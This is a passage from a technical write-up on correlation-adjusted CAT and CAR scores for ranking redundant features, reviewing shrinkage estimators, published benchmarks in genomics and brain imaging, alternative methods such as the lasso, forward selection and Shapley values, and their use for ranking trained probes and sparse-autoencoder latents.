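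*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that duplicate latents tend to fire together, but some redundant latents do not. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds many pairs of frequently firing latents that point in nearly opposite directions. Each pair represents a single line, with one latent covering the positive half and the other the negative half. If positions on the line are normally distributed around zero, the correlation between the two latents is −0.47, which is far from −1 even though each is off whenever the other fires. The two belong together in a ranking, but a correlation threshold of 0.85 would list them separately.

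The cosine between decoder directions has no sampling error, but it is an unreliable substitute for a poorly estimated correlation. It can be high for latents that never fire together, as in the splits described earlier. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that it can also be zero for latents that always fire together in proportion, even though such latents are redundant for detecting a concept.

### Estimators that avoid a single λ

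*CorShrink* (Dey and Stephens, 2018) instead shrinks each correlation by a different amount. It first applies the Fisher transformation, z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which gives correlations of any size roughly the same standard error. It then estimates the distribution of the true values from all the pairs and shrinks each estimate accordingly. With 100 examples, a correlation of 0.95 is about 18 standard errors from zero after the transformation, while one of 0.05 is about half a standard error from zero. The method can therefore leave the first nearly intact and remove most of the second, which makes it suitable for a large dictionary that contains only a few copies.

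In simulations with 100 features and between 30 and 1,000 examples, CorShrink estimated correlation matrices more accurately than Schäfer and Strimmer's method when most true correlations were near zero. But Dey and Stephens warn that CorShrink's estimated matrix is typically close to singular when there are far fewer examples than features, so its inverse is unstable. The CAT score needs the inverse square root, so CorShrink can't simply replace the usual estimator. Mixing its estimate with a small fraction of the identity matrix would make the inverse more stable but allow a little overcounting.

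Most other recent estimators adjust eigenvalues instead. A single λ applies the same rule to every eigenvalue, while nonlinear shrinkage can adjust each one differently (*Mens*, 2026). *Mens* extends nonlinear shrinkage to data that become normal after a separate transformation of each variable. This extension won't work well for a latent that is zero on most inputs, because no such transformation can spread out identical values. *SCOPE* (2025) estimates the covariance matrix and its inverse together, which is closer to what the CAT score requires. *Symmetry-Aware Convex Shrinkage for High-Dimensional Covariance Estimation* (2026) combines nonlinear shrinkage with known symmetries among the variables, but SAE latents have no obvious symmetries.

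Nonlinear shrinkage normally keeps the eigenvectors of the sample matrix, and these may not reveal a small group of copies. A standard result for normal data is that a group begins to show up in the leading eigenvectors only if its eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(d/n), for n examples and d features that are otherwise uncorrelated. With 20,480 features and 1,000 examples, this threshold is 5.5, so five exact copies, with an eigenvalue of 5, fall below it. The copies are still easy to spot in the individual correlations, because the correlations between them are 1, while chance correlations are typically around 0.03.

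In *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation*, Chalvidal, Coeurdoux and Vanden-Eijnden (2026) also adjust the eigenvectors. They train a neural network to turn random noise into samples that resemble the data, stop before it reproduces the data exactly, and calculate the covariance from its samples. On brain scans with twice as many variables as examples, their estimate predicted held-out data better than standard shrinkage. A dictionary with 20 latents per example would be a much harder test. The method also requires training a network for each dataset.

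The most practical option for a dictionary with a few copies may be to split it into groups and assume that features in different groups are uncorrelated. *Empirical Bayes method for reducing false discovery rates of correlation matrices* makes this assumption for genes, and its method produced fewer false correlations than existing methods on simulated data. Zuber and Strimmer recommend an estimator that matches any known group structure. Each group can then have its own λ. With 1,000 examples, five exact copies in a separate group would have a λ of about 0.002 and a total of 36.1, compared with a total of at least 132 when the whole dictionary shares one λ. The researcher still has to find the groups, preferably using separate data, because some of the high sample correlations used to choose them will be due to chance.

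## How has the score performed in tests?

CAT scores, and the related CAR scores for numerical labels, have usually matched or beaten scores that ignore correlation, though the gains were often small. The statisticians who devised the scores ran most of the tests, which use genes, metabolites and simulated data rather than neural networks. The tests also provide little evidence about near-copies, because the correlated features in the simulations usually each contributed something different.

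### Recovering known genes

Zuber and Strimmer tested whether CAT scores could pick out genes known to be informative. Each artificial dataset had 1,000 genes and eight samples per class, and only the first 100 genes had different class means. They generated 500 datasets for each of six correlation structures:

- no correlation
- ten blocks of 100 genes, in which neighbouring genes have a correlation of 0.99 in absolute value, and the correlation fades with distance
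- one block of the 100 informative genes, with pairwise correlations of 0.7, and another of the remaining 900, with pairwise correlations of 0.3
- three structures estimated from real gene data, two of them from colon and breast cancer

The task is hard with so few samples. For half of the informative genes, the class means differ by less than 0.67 standard deviations, which corresponds to a t-score below 1.35. About 180 of the 900 uninformative genes would exceed that score by chance.

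With no correlation, CAT scores and t-scores performed identically. CAT scores did better in the other five structures. The gains were largest in the two artificial ones, and in the ten-block structure their ranking was almost perfect. In the three realistic structures, using the true correlations instead of estimates improved the results further, so estimation error had made them noticeably worse.

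However, the two largest gains came from grouped scores, so they don't show that individual CAT scores rank highly correlated genes well. The ten-block structure also suited grouping, because the informative genes filled exactly one block. At the threshold of 0.85, a gene's group includes up to 16 neighbours on each side, and grouping by the true correlations would never mix informative and uninformative genes. Another method, which averages t-scores over correlated genes, did about as well in both artificial structures. This suggests that much of the gain comes from pooling evidence within blocks.

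The correlated genes also differed from near-copies of a probe in that their correlation added evidence instead of reducing it. Zuber and Strimmer drew each informative gene's gap at random, regardless of its correlation with its neighbours. Two genes with a correlation of 0.99 could therefore have gaps of 1 and −0.5 standard deviations, whereas a near-copy of a probe has nearly the same gap as the original. Such a mismatch makes a pair very informative, because subtracting one gene from the other cancels most of the noise but not the signal. The squared separation of a pair like this averages about 100, compared with 2 for two uncorrelated genes and 1 for two near-copies. In the structure with correlations of 0.7, correlation also raises the average squared separation for the informative genes as a whole, from 100 to 330.

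Real data can contain true redundancy, but then nobody knows the correct ranking. In the prostate cancer example described earlier, only four metabolites were in the top ten by both t-score and grouped CAT score, so the adjustment clearly changed the ranking, but nobody knows whether it improved it. Zuber and Strimmer caution that the high ranks of nicotinamide and guanosine, which belong to the two correlated pairs at the top, could reflect patients' medication rather than the progress of the disease.

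### Classifying cancers

Prediction error can be measured without knowing which genes matter. Ahdesmäki and Strimmer used it to compare two classifiers on four cancer datasets. One ranked genes by t-score and ignored correlations when classifying, while the other ranked them by CAT score and used LDA. Both dropped only the genes that were very probably uninformative. They split each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this with 20 different splits. They selected the genes again each time, so the test samples did not influence the selection.

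| Data | Samples | Classes | Error with t-scores | Genes kept | Error with CAT scores | Genes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 102 | 2 | 6.4% | 166 | 5.5% | 131 |
| Lymphoma | 62 | 3 | 5.2% | 162 | 0.4% | 392 |
| Small round blue cell tumours | 63 | 4 | 0.1% | 90 | 0.0% | 89 |
| Brain | 42 | 5 | 18.9% | 33 | 15.3% | 102 |

The CAT version had the lower error every time, and it also beat the older method PAM. But the samples are small, and the difference amounts to about one person out of 102 for prostate cancer and between one and two samples out of 42 for brain cancer. Taking correlation into account also didn't reliably shorten the gene list. It removed 35 genes for prostate cancer but more than doubled the number for lymphoma and tripled it for brain cancer.

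Part of the advantage depended on the rule for choosing how many genes to keep. With a different rule, the CAT version still did better on all four datasets, but its lead shrank from 4.8 to 1.9 percentage points for lymphoma and from 3.7 to 1.6 for brain cancer.

A more basic problem is that the two versions differ in both the ranking and the classifier. LDA might have done just as well with genes ranked by t-score, since it corrects for correlation between genes when it combines them. Separating the two effects would require running LDA on both rankings, with the same number of genes from each.

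### CAR scores against other methods

Zuber and Strimmer simulated numerical labels and compared their method, CAR scores, with several kinds of regression. They measured each method's prediction error beyond the unavoidable noise, as a fraction of that noise. CAR scores had a lower error than the elastic net in 15 of 20 settings.

The elastic net's five wins were all in simulations with eight variables, and they included all four settings with the most noise. One of these designs had 50 examples and a correlation of 0.85 between neighbouring variables. With little noise, the added error was 0.110 for CAR scores and 0.147 for the elastic net. With six times the noise, it was 0.121 for CAR scores and 0.095 for the elastic net. In the noisy case, CAR scores found an average of 2.2 of the three useful variables, compared with 2.7 for the elastic net.

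CAR scores did best in a design with 40 variables, of which ten were useful and had pairwise correlations of 0.9. With 50 examples, they kept 8.5 of the ten on average, along with 0.6 useless variables, while the elastic net kept 5.2 useful and 2.9 useless ones. Each of the ten had its own effect on the label, so the right answer was to keep them all, which is not the case with near-copies of a probe. With 100 examples in the same design, a measure proposed by Genizi, which averages the squared CAR scores of correlated variables, had a lower added error than CAR scores (0.155 compared with 0.172).

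Zuber and Strimmer also predicted the ages of 30 people from gene activity in their brains. They first cut 11,940 genes to 403 using each gene's own correlation with age, then compared models by cross-validation. With 85 genes, the error was 0.296 for CAR scores and 0.342 for the elastic net. With 36 genes, it was 0.336 for CAR scores and 0.401 for the lasso (regression with an L1 penalty). All these errors are probably too low, because they chose the 403 genes using the ages of all 30 people, including those later held out for testing.

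Neither the simulations nor the brain data included a model built from plain correlations, so they can't show how much decorrelation helped. A later study, *A novel algorithm for simultaneous SNP selection in high-dimensional genome-wide association studies* (Zuber, Duarte Silva and Strimmer, 2012), made this comparison using real DNA sequences from 697 people and artificial traits with known genetic causes. The features were 8,020 SNPs, which are single-letter differences in DNA. One trait had 38 causal SNPs among them and the other had 71. The table shows how many causal SNPs each ranking placed in lists of various lengths, averaged over 200 simulations.

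| Trait | Length of list | Causal SNPs found by CAR score | Causal SNPs found by plain correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (38 causal) | 20 | 4.19 | 3.95 |
| First | 51 | 5.85 | 5.42 |
| First | 176 | 8.99 | 8.06 |
| Second (71 causal) | 1 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Second | 15 | 1.88 | 1.97 |
| Second | 31 | 2.93 | 2.85 |
| Second | 59 | 4.34 | 3.82 |

Zuber and colleagues conclude that CAR scores were the only method to improve on plain correlation uniformly. This slightly overstates the result, because plain correlation did better in the two shortest lists for the second trait. Elsewhere, the gains were mostly below one SNP, although they were larger in very long lists. A researcher who can examine only ten or fifteen features would have gained little or nothing from using CAR scores.

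The study also included a trait that none of the SNPs influenced, so the correct number to select was zero. Plain correlation typically selected none, but CAR scores typically selected 34, even though both methods used the same false discovery rate cutoff. This suggests that the usual way of estimating that rate can be unreliable for decorrelated scores.

Zuber and colleagues removed more than 9,000 duplicates from the original 24,487 SNPs before calculating any scores. This was sensible, but it means that the study did not test how the score handles exact copies. The remaining correlations were fairly weak, and even the causal SNPs found most often within the same gene had average correlations of at most 0.33.

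### Survival times and outside benchmarks

The largest comparisons with other methods use a version of the score for survival times, which are unknown for patients still alive when a study ends. Welchowski, Zuber and Schmid (2019), in *Correlation‐adjusted regression survival scores for high‐dimensional variable selection*, correlate the decorrelated features with the logarithm of survival time, and compensate for the unknown times by giving extra weight to patients whose deaths the study recorded. In simulations with correlations of up to 0.75, their CARS score recovered informative features better than scores that examined each feature separately. It also beat the lasso, but they had not tuned the lasso's penalty in the main comparison.

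*Benchmark of filter methods for feature selection* (Bommert, Welchowski and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 rankings on 11 cancer datasets, each with over 22,000 genes. For each ranking, the researchers fitted a survival model to the top genes and measured its error on other patients. On all 11 datasets, CARS did better than two rankings that score each gene separately, one by plain correlation and the other by a standard survival test. This is the clearest evidence that adjusting for correlation can help on real data, although two of the four researchers had devised CARS.

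Two simpler methods make the result less impressive. One ranks genes by their variance and ignores survival, yet it beat CARS on six of the 11 datasets. The other uses no genes and predicts the same survival curve for every patient. It beat each ranking on at least nine datasets, though its margin over CARS was very small. The genes therefore added no predictive value in this test, and a good result may mean mainly that a ranking did little to worsen the predictions.

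Fletcher and Sinha (2026), who had no part in devising the score, report less favourable results in *Benchmark of biomarker identification and prognostic modeling methods on diverse censored data*. They simulated 1,000 features, of which 20, 50 or 100 affected survival. The features were either independent or all had correlations of 0.5 with one another. The methods that did well on every measure were the adaptive lasso, which penalises some weights more than others, and CoxBoost, which builds a survival model in many small steps. CARS was not among the best, but it took only about a quarter of a second, compared with 30 to 40 seconds for the lasso.

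Fletcher and Sinha's results depend on both the order of the features and how many they kept. They tried two rules for finding the point where the sorted CARS scores level off, and the stricter one led to fewer false discoveries and generally better predictions. A researcher who only wants the ten best features wouldn't need to choose a cutoff this way. The simulation also doesn't test redundancy, because every pair of features has the same correlation, so there are no separate groups of copies. Fletcher and Sinha also used CARS to cut 20,240 genes to 3,000 in real bladder cancer data, partly because it is fast and favours features that are less correlated with others.

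Other researchers have used the original CAT score. *A lung cancer risk classifier comprising genome maintenance genes* ranks genes by CAT score before fitting an LDA classifier. Zuber and colleagues mention a study by Allen and Tibshirani that also found the score's rankings favourable.

### Whitening before fitting a model

Some studies whiten the features before fitting an ordinary model. *MIP-BOOST* (Kenney, Chiaromonte and Felici, 2018) tested this on 100 simulated features, ten of them useful, with correlations of 0.9 between neighbours. A search for the best set of ten features missed many of the useful ones without whitening. Whitening the features first let the search find nearly all of them, provided the signal's variance was at least three quarters of the noise variance.

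Whitening made two other methods worse. Both the lasso and forward selection, which adds one feature at a time, kept more useless features than before. In some settings, forward selection kept all 100.

The CAR score helps explain why. When features are exactly uncorrelated in a sample, all three methods add them in the same order, starting with the one most correlated with the label. For whitened features, those correlations are the CAR scores. (Kenney and colleagues whitened with covariances rather than correlations, but their simulated features all had the same true variance, so the difference is small.) The methods must therefore have differed mainly in how many features they kept. The results support the CAR ranking but also show that a good ranking can produce a poor selection if the cutoff is wrong.

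However, Kenney and colleagues ran only five or ten simulations per setting, and with 1,000 features they whitened with the true covariance matrix, which is unknown for real data. When they increased the correlation between useful and useless features, every method became less effective, even with whitening.

In *Improving Clinical Interpretability of Linear Neuroimaging Models Through Feature Whitening*, Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026) applied the CAT score's form of whitening to brain scans. They trained classifiers to distinguish healthy people from people with bipolar disorder (861 participants in total) or schizophrenia (604 participants). The 280 features were the volumes of grey matter and fluid in 140 brain regions. They whitened pairs of features they expected to be correlated based on anatomy, rather than all the features together. They partly decorrelated the left and right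 versions of each region, then fully decorrelated the grey matter and fluid volumes within each region.

Whitening hardly changed accuracy. The AUROC went from 0.764 to 0.762 for bipolar disorder and from 0.817 to 0.810 for schizophrenia, and neither difference was statistically significant. The list of the seven most heavily weighted features changed much more. Only three of the original features stayed on it for bipolar disorder, and only two for schizophrenia. In the original schizophrenia model, the left and right pallidum and the left and right putamen had the four largest weights. After whitening, only the right pallidum and right putamen remained in the top seven, so the list had fewer near-duplicates.

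These rankings are not CAT scores, however, because Petiton and colleagues converted the weights back to the original features before ranking them. Whitening loses no information, so without a penalty the converted weights would have been identical to those learned on the original features. The rankings changed because the classifier had an L2 penalty, which pushes the left and right versions of a region toward equal weights on the original features but allows larger differences between them on whitened features.

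Petiton and colleagues tested whether the new rankings were easier to interpret by comparing them with earlier findings from ENIGMA, an international project that combines brain scans from many studies. For bipolar disorder, whitening significantly improved the agreement for regions of the cortex. For schizophrenia, some expected regions moved up the ranking, but the overall correlation with ENIGMA's findings was not significant. They attribute this to differences in how the two brain atlases divide the brain into regions.

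Agreement with earlier findings is weak evidence that a ranking handles redundancy well. ENIGMA's analyses typically compare patients and healthy people one region at a time, so both sides of a region can rank high if each differs between the groups. A ranking that avoided redundancy by listing only one side would then agree less well with ENIGMA. Ordinary t-scores also treat each region separately, so they might have agreed best.

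## Do other ways of adjusting for correlation rank redundant features better?

For a short list, the best methods choose features one at a time or keep one feature per cluster. They can rank a strong probe first without ranking its copies right after it. The CAT score is halfway between no adjustment and the full adjustment in LDA's weights. Full adjustment works best when informative features are rare, but it gives near-copies scores close to zero. Methods that divide credit, such as Shapley values, push copies down the ranking, as the CAT score does.

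### Three scores on one scale

The t-scores t, the CAT scores P^−½t and LDA's weights for standardised features, P⁻¹t, differ only in the power of P. The weights need one more step before they are comparable with the other two, because their sampling errors have different sizes. Dividing each weight by its standard error gives the fully adjusted score:

full score for feature i = (P⁻¹t)ᵢ / √(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

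Removing feature i and refitting the classifier lowers T² by the square of this score. The table shows the three scores for the earlier examples: the five copies with t = 6 and correlations of 0.95, the independent probe C, and probes A and D, which have a correlation of 0.6.

| Score | Question it answers | Each copy | C | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-score | How well does the feature separate the classes alone? | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
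| CAT score | What is its share of the joint evidence? | 2.74 | 4 | 4.74 | 1.58 |
| Full score | How much evidence would the other features lack without it? | 0.31 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

For numerical labels, the counterpart of the full score is the t-score that statistical software prints beside each regression coefficient. It ranks features in the same order as partial correlation, which is the correlation between a feature and the label after removing the linear effects of all other features from both. Zuber and Strimmer object that partial correlations don't equal ordinary correlations even when the features are uncorrelated. In that case, though, the two differ only in size and rank the features in the same order.

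A more serious problem is that ranking by partial correlation can miss useful variables that are strongly correlated with each other. In their simulation with ten useful variables and pairwise correlations of 0.9, it found only 2.5 of the ten with 50 examples, while CAR scores found 8.5. The CAR scores used shrinkage, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Genizi's measure (described below) found 8.4 without it. When neighbouring variables had correlations of only 0.5 and there was little noise, partial correlations and CAR scores gave equally accurate predictions.

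### The case for full adjustment

Fan, Jin and Yao (2013) argue in *Optimal Classification in Sparse Gaussian Graphic Model* for full adjustment when there are many more features than examples and only a few features differ, weakly, between the classes. They compare three ways to select features, which amount to applying a cutoff to the t-scores, the CAT scores or the full scores. They call the last innovated thresholding, after a term from time series analysis.

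Suppose a researcher bets that feature i is informative and wants the weighted sum of all the features that best reveals its signal. With m for the weights and μ for the true differences between the classes, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to mᵀμ/√(mᵀΣm). It is highest when m is proportional to

Σ⁻¹μ = μᵢ × (column i of Σ⁻¹) + the sum over all other features k of μₖ × (column k of Σ⁻¹)

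The researcher doesn't know which other features are informative, so they can't calculate the second part. But if informative features are rare, feature i will seldom be correlated with another informative feature, and leaving out the second part makes little difference. The remaining part is column i of Σ⁻¹, which gives the full score.

Fan and colleagues illustrate this with features that come in correlated pairs. Σ⁻¹ has ones on its diagonal and h between the two members of a pair, so their correlation is −h. At most one member of each pair is informative, with strength τ. Its signal-to-noise ratio is then

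t-score: τ√(1 − h²)

CAT score: τ[√(1 + h) + √(1 − h)]/2

full score: τ

With h = 0.9 and τ = 1, these are 0.44, 0.85 and 1. An informative feature with a t-score of 2 would have a CAT score of 3.89 and a full score of 4.59.

The other member of the pair is a suppressor, with a t-score of zero. Its full score is 4.13 in absolute size, nearly as high as its partner's. That high score is appropriate for building a classifier, because including the suppressor raises T² from 4 to 21. It is less helpful to a researcher looking for latents that respond to truth, since the suppressor doesn't. The CAT score separates the two more clearly, with absolute sizes of 3.89 for the partner and 2.44 for the suppressor.

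Fan and colleagues also prove that whether classification is possible can depend on the choice of score. As the number of features grows, no classifier does better than guessing if the signals are below a minimum strength. Full scores, with a cutoff chosen from the data, classify almost perfectly whenever the signals are above this minimum. With h = 0.9, t-scores need signals 2.3 times as strong as the minimum, while CAT scores need signals only 1.2 times as strong. So the CAT score gets most of the benefit of full adjustment even in a setting that favours full adjustment. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) extends the ordering of the three ratios from pairs to any case where Σ⁻¹ has few non-zero entries in each row.

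These results assume a good estimate of Σ⁻¹, which is hard to get for a large dictionary. *Partial Correlation Screening for Estimating Large Precision Matrices, with Applications to Classification* (Huang, Jin and Yao, 2014) tested the same classifier with different estimates of Σ⁻¹ on two gene datasets, each with fewer than 200 samples and more than 8,000 genes. The classifier made significantly more errors with the graphical lasso, a standard estimator, than with the paper's own method.

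### Why copies nearly vanish

The argument for full adjustment does not hold when all the correlated features are informative. For each of the five copies, the probe's own t-score contributes 24.03 to its full score and the other four contribute −23.72, which leaves 0.31. Jin and Ke call this kind of interference "signal cancellation".

With a standard error of 1, a full score of 0.31 is indistinguishable from zero. A cutoff of 2 would remove all five copies, and with them 37.5 of the 53.5 that they and C together contribute to T². The CAT score of 2.74 would at least pass that cutoff.

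Probes trained to detect the same concept are all informative by design, so they violate the assumption that informative features are rare. A large dictionary may come closer to satisfying it, for example if one latent tracks truth and shares noise with several unrelated latents. But the assumption fails if the dictionary has several near-copies of the truth latent. Jin and Ke's remedy, graphlet screening, evaluates small sets of correlated features together, much as the grouped CAT score does.

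### The lasso and the elastic net

The lasso can also produce a ranking, from the order in which features enter the model as its penalty falls. A version for LDA chooses the weights w that minimise

½wᵀPw − tᵀw + c(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

This gives LDA's weights, P⁻¹t, when c is zero, and sets every weight to zero when c is large enough. As c falls, feature i gets a nonzero weight once the part of its t-score that the current weights don't explain, tᵢ − (Pw)ᵢ, reaches c in absolute value.

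If all five copies have exactly t = 6, they enter together at c = 6, and C follows at c = 4. Each copy's weight is then (6 − c)/4.8, while C's is 4 − c. Ranking by order of entry therefore puts the copies first, but ranking by weight puts C first when the penalty c is below about 3.5.

Small differences between the copies change this completely. Suppose one has t = 6 and the other four have t = 5.8. The best copy still enters at c = 6, but the others now enter only at c = 2, after C and the earlier probe E (t = 3, independent errors). The list then begins with one copy, C and E, which is the best possible short list. But the gap of 0.2 is smaller than its standard error of 0.32, so a new sample could easily put a different copy first and move this one near the bottom.

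The elastic net adds an L2 penalty, which keeps correlated features together. With a penalty of ½(w₁² + w₂² + …), the other four copies enter at c = 5.6, well before C. The list becomes more stable, but the copies fill the first five places again.

### Choosing features one at a time or by cluster

Greedy forward selection starts with the feature that has the highest T² on its own, then repeatedly adds whichever feature raises T² most. In the example, it takes one copy, then C (which adds 16), then E (which adds 9). A second copy would add only 0.9. The grouped CAT score gives the same list when only one copy is listed, but forward selection doesn't require a correlation threshold.

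Forward selection is also practical for large dictionaries, because each step uses only correlations with the features already chosen. Picking ten latents from 16,384 requires computing about 164,000 correlations, while the full matrix has 134 million distinct ones. Huang and colleagues use a similar stepwise search to estimate each row of Σ⁻¹, and their method processed 10,237 genes in about 7.5 minutes.

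Forward selection can miss features that work only in combination. The earlier pair of probes, with t-scores of 0.6 and −0.6 and a correlation of 0.99, has a joint T² of 72, more than all five copies and C together. Each probe adds only 0.36 to T² at first, so forward selection would not pick either until after C and E. CAT scores would rank both at the top if the correlation estimate is accurate.

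Clustering features at a correlation threshold gives the same short list if the researcher ranks only the feature with the highest t-score in each cluster. Choosing the best of several copies exaggerates its score, but for five equally good copies with a correlation of 0.95, it does so by only about 0.26 on average, which is small next to a t-score of 6.

Keeping only one representative per cluster can discard useful evidence, though. In the earlier example of two probes with t-scores of 6.0 and 5.4 and a correlation of 0.99, the second probe adds 14.7 to T² by cancelling noise in the first. Clustering discards the second probe, whereas forward selection would place it between C and E. Forward selection is therefore preferable if the researcher wants a good classifier, and clustering if they want a list of distinct signals.

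Methods that build a model step by step also tend to give one copy nearly all the credit. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) shows this for boosting, which fits a sequence of small decision trees, each to the errors left by the earlier ones. In a group of five equally important features with correlations of 0.9, the leading feature's share of the credit grew with the number of trees. Averaging many independently trained models kept its share flat. Repeating forward selection on resampled data could similarly help by showing which copies are interchangeable.

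### Other ways to divide the evidence

Some methods keep the CAT score's aim of dividing all of T² among the features but divide it differently. Genizi's measure starts from the squared CAT scores and redistributes them:

share of feature i = the sum over k of (P^½)ᵢₖ² × CATₖ²

Since (P^½)ᵢₖ is the correlation between feature i and decorrelated feature k, each original feature gets credit from every decorrelated feature that resembles it.

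This makes no difference to the five copies, which still get 7.5 each, but it greatly reduces the gaps between the scores of unequal copies. The probes with t-scores of 6.0 and 5.4 and a correlation of 0.99 have squared CAT scores of 49.6 and 1.1, while Genizi's measure gives them 28.7 and 21.9.

With two features, Shapley values and Genizi's measure both give the first feature a share of (T² + t₁² − t₂²)/2 and the second the rest. They can differ when there are more features. For the earlier probes at layers 10, 15 and 20, which have a total T² of 45, layer 15 gets a share of 12.3 from Genizi's measure and 13.5 from Shapley values. Layer 15's squared CAT score is 4.6, so the CAT score penalises a probe much more for lying between two others.

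Dividing T² more evenly also gives more credit to features that add nothing. Probe D gets 4.5 of the total 25 under both Genizi's measure and Shapley values, compared with 2.5 under the CAT score.

The Hoffman–Pratt measure avoids this by multiplying each feature's t-score by its LDA weight. The products add up to T², with 7.5 for each of the five copies and zero for D. But a product can be negative. For the pair with t-scores of 6.0 and 5.4, the products are 197 and −147, which make little sense as shares of a T² of 50.7. Zuber and Strimmer reject the measure partly for this reason.

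Computing Shapley values exactly requires T² for every subset of the features, which is about a million subsets for 20 probes. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that Shapley values take much more computation than leaving out one feature at a time and add little. Both measures rank the five copies below C, so the extra computation doesn't improve the order. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) gives an example in which a feature's Shapley value is β²/d, where β is its coefficient and d is the number of features, so the value approaches zero as d grows.

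Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that the right measure of importance depends on its purpose. Leaving out one feature at a time suits selecting features, because it treats shared information as redundant. To explain which features carry a signal, they extend Genizi's measure to nonlinear relationships. In their example of two identical features, both get full credit, whereas Genizi's formula would give each half. They warn that a high score under their measure doesn't mean a feature belongs in a minimal set.

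### Bias against large groups

Statisticians have found the same problem in rankings that don't use P. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), Toloşi and Lengauer (2011) named it "correlation bias", in which features in a larger correlated group get lower scores than features in an equally informative smaller group. If the group is large enough, all its members can look irrelevant. The CAT score also has this bias, as the five copies illustrate.

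The bias can push informative features below useless ones when the informative features are highly correlated. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) found this with two common scores for decision trees, one based on Shapley values, and reduced the problem with its own score, MDI+. *ControlBurn* (2021) instead selects a sparse set of trees, so that fewer redundant features share the credit.

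Other studies find that correlation raises features' scores instead of lowering them. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024) simulated two correlated features and an equally important independent one, and scored each feature by how much worse a random forest predicted after shuffling its values. As the correlation increased, the two correlated features rose above the independent one. Toloşi and Lengauer studied groups of interchangeable features, while the correlated features in the studies that found the opposite bias could differ in how much they contributed. Several probes for one concept are closer to interchangeable features, so their scores are more likely to be too low than too high.

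Correlation within a group still affects the group's score. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) found that the relative importance of informative groups fell as the correlation within them decreased, although their true importance had not changed in the same way. The grouped CAT score instead rises as correlation falls, if the t-scores stay fixed. Five probes, each with t = 6, have a grouped score of 6.12 at a correlation of 0.95 and 7.75 at 0.5, because probes with less correlated errors provide more evidence together.

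The table compares the methods, with "useless" meaning that a feature has zero weight in LDA once all the others are present.

| Method | Scores preserve the total T² | Treats copies equally | Gives useless additions zero | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-score | No | Yes | No | Very low |
| CAT score (squared) | Yes | Yes | No | One matrix root |
| Full score (squared) | No | Yes, but near zero | Yes | One matrix inverse |
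| Lasso | No | Only if their t-scores are equal | Often | A fit for each penalty |
| Elastic net | No | Nearly | No | A fit for each pair of penalties |
| Forward selection | Yes, if it adds every feature | No | Often | One pass over the features per step |
| Genizi's measure | Yes | Yes | No | One matrix root |
| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | No | All subsets, or a sample of them |
| Hoffman–Pratt measure | Yes, with some negative shares | Yes | Yes | One matrix inverse |
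| One representative per cluster | No | No | Only if it merges them with a better feature | All pairwise correlations |

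## What changes when the features are themselves trained probes?

Researchers train all the probes for a concept on the same kind of labels, so good probes inevitably resemble one another, and a flaw in the data can affect them all. CAT scores can still rank the probes, but researchers need to compute the scores on data not used to train the probes, and should merge near-copies first.

### Ranking by likeness to the best probe

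For probes on one layer, the t-score measures how closely a probe resembles the best linear probe. Let Σ be the within-class covariance of the activations and δ the difference between their class means. A probe with weights w has a gap of wᵀδ between its class means and a within-class variance of wᵀΣw, so its t-score is

t = c wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw)

where c = 1/√(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). The best linear probe is the LDA probe, w* = Σ⁻¹δ, and its t-score is t* = c√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). The within-class covariance between the outputs of the two probes is

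wᵀΣw* = wᵀΣΣ⁻¹δ = wᵀδ

This is the same as the gap between the first probe's class means. Dividing it by both probes' standard deviations gives their within-class correlation, r:

r = wᵀδ / (√(wᵀΣw) √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)) = t / t*

So t = t* × r, and sorting probes by t-score sorts them by their correlation with the best probe.

The probes at the top of the list must therefore also resemble one another. If two probes each have a correlation of r with the best probe, their correlation with each other is at least 2r² − 1. Two probes that each reach 97% of the best possible t-score thus have a correlation of at least 0.88 with each other, which is above the 0.85 threshold at which Zuber and Strimmer group features.

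The identity also shows how much credit CAT scores give to a probe that adds nothing. Suppose the best probe is in the set with t = 10, and a second probe has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and so t = 9. T² is 100 with or without the second probe, but the CAT scores are 8.47 and 5.31. The second probe gets 28% of the total. In general, its share is

½ (1 − √(1 − r²))

| Correlation with the best probe | t-score | CAT score of best probe | CAT score of other probe | Other probe's share of T² |
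|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 9.66 | 2.59 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 8.47 | 5.31 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 7.55 | 6.55 | 43% |

Probe D's 10% share in the earlier example, where its correlation with A was 0.6, follows the same formula.

Every CAT score depends on the other features in the set. If the researcher had never trained the best probe, the probe with t = 9 would have a CAT score of 9 instead of 5.31. For genes, the measuring device largely fixes the set, but a researcher can train any number of probes, and training twenty at one layer and two at another changes the scores at both. SAE latents have a similar problem, because a new training seed produces a different dictionary. Choi and colleagues reduce it by using a separate optimisation to find the active latents for each input, which made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average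 of six standard SAEs.

### A ceiling on the total

The joint T² of linear probes trained on one layer can't exceed the T² of the layer's activations, however many probes there are. LDA combines the probes' outputs into a weighted sum, and each output is a weighted sum of the activations. The combination is therefore another linear probe, so its t-score can't exceed t*.

How quickly a set approaches the ceiling depends on how the probes differ. Suppose each has a correlation of r with the best probe and otherwise deviates from it in its own random way, as might happen with probes trained on separate small samples. Any two then have a correlation of r², and k of them together reach this fraction of the ceiling:

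kr² / (1 + (k − 1)r²)

With r = 0.5, one probe captures 25% of the available evidence, five capture 63%, twenty capture 87% and a hundred capture 97%. Weak probes can therefore be valuable together, even though each of the hundred has a squared CAT score below 1% of the ceiling. With r = 0.9, one probe captures 81% and five capture 96%, so training more is hardly worthwhile.

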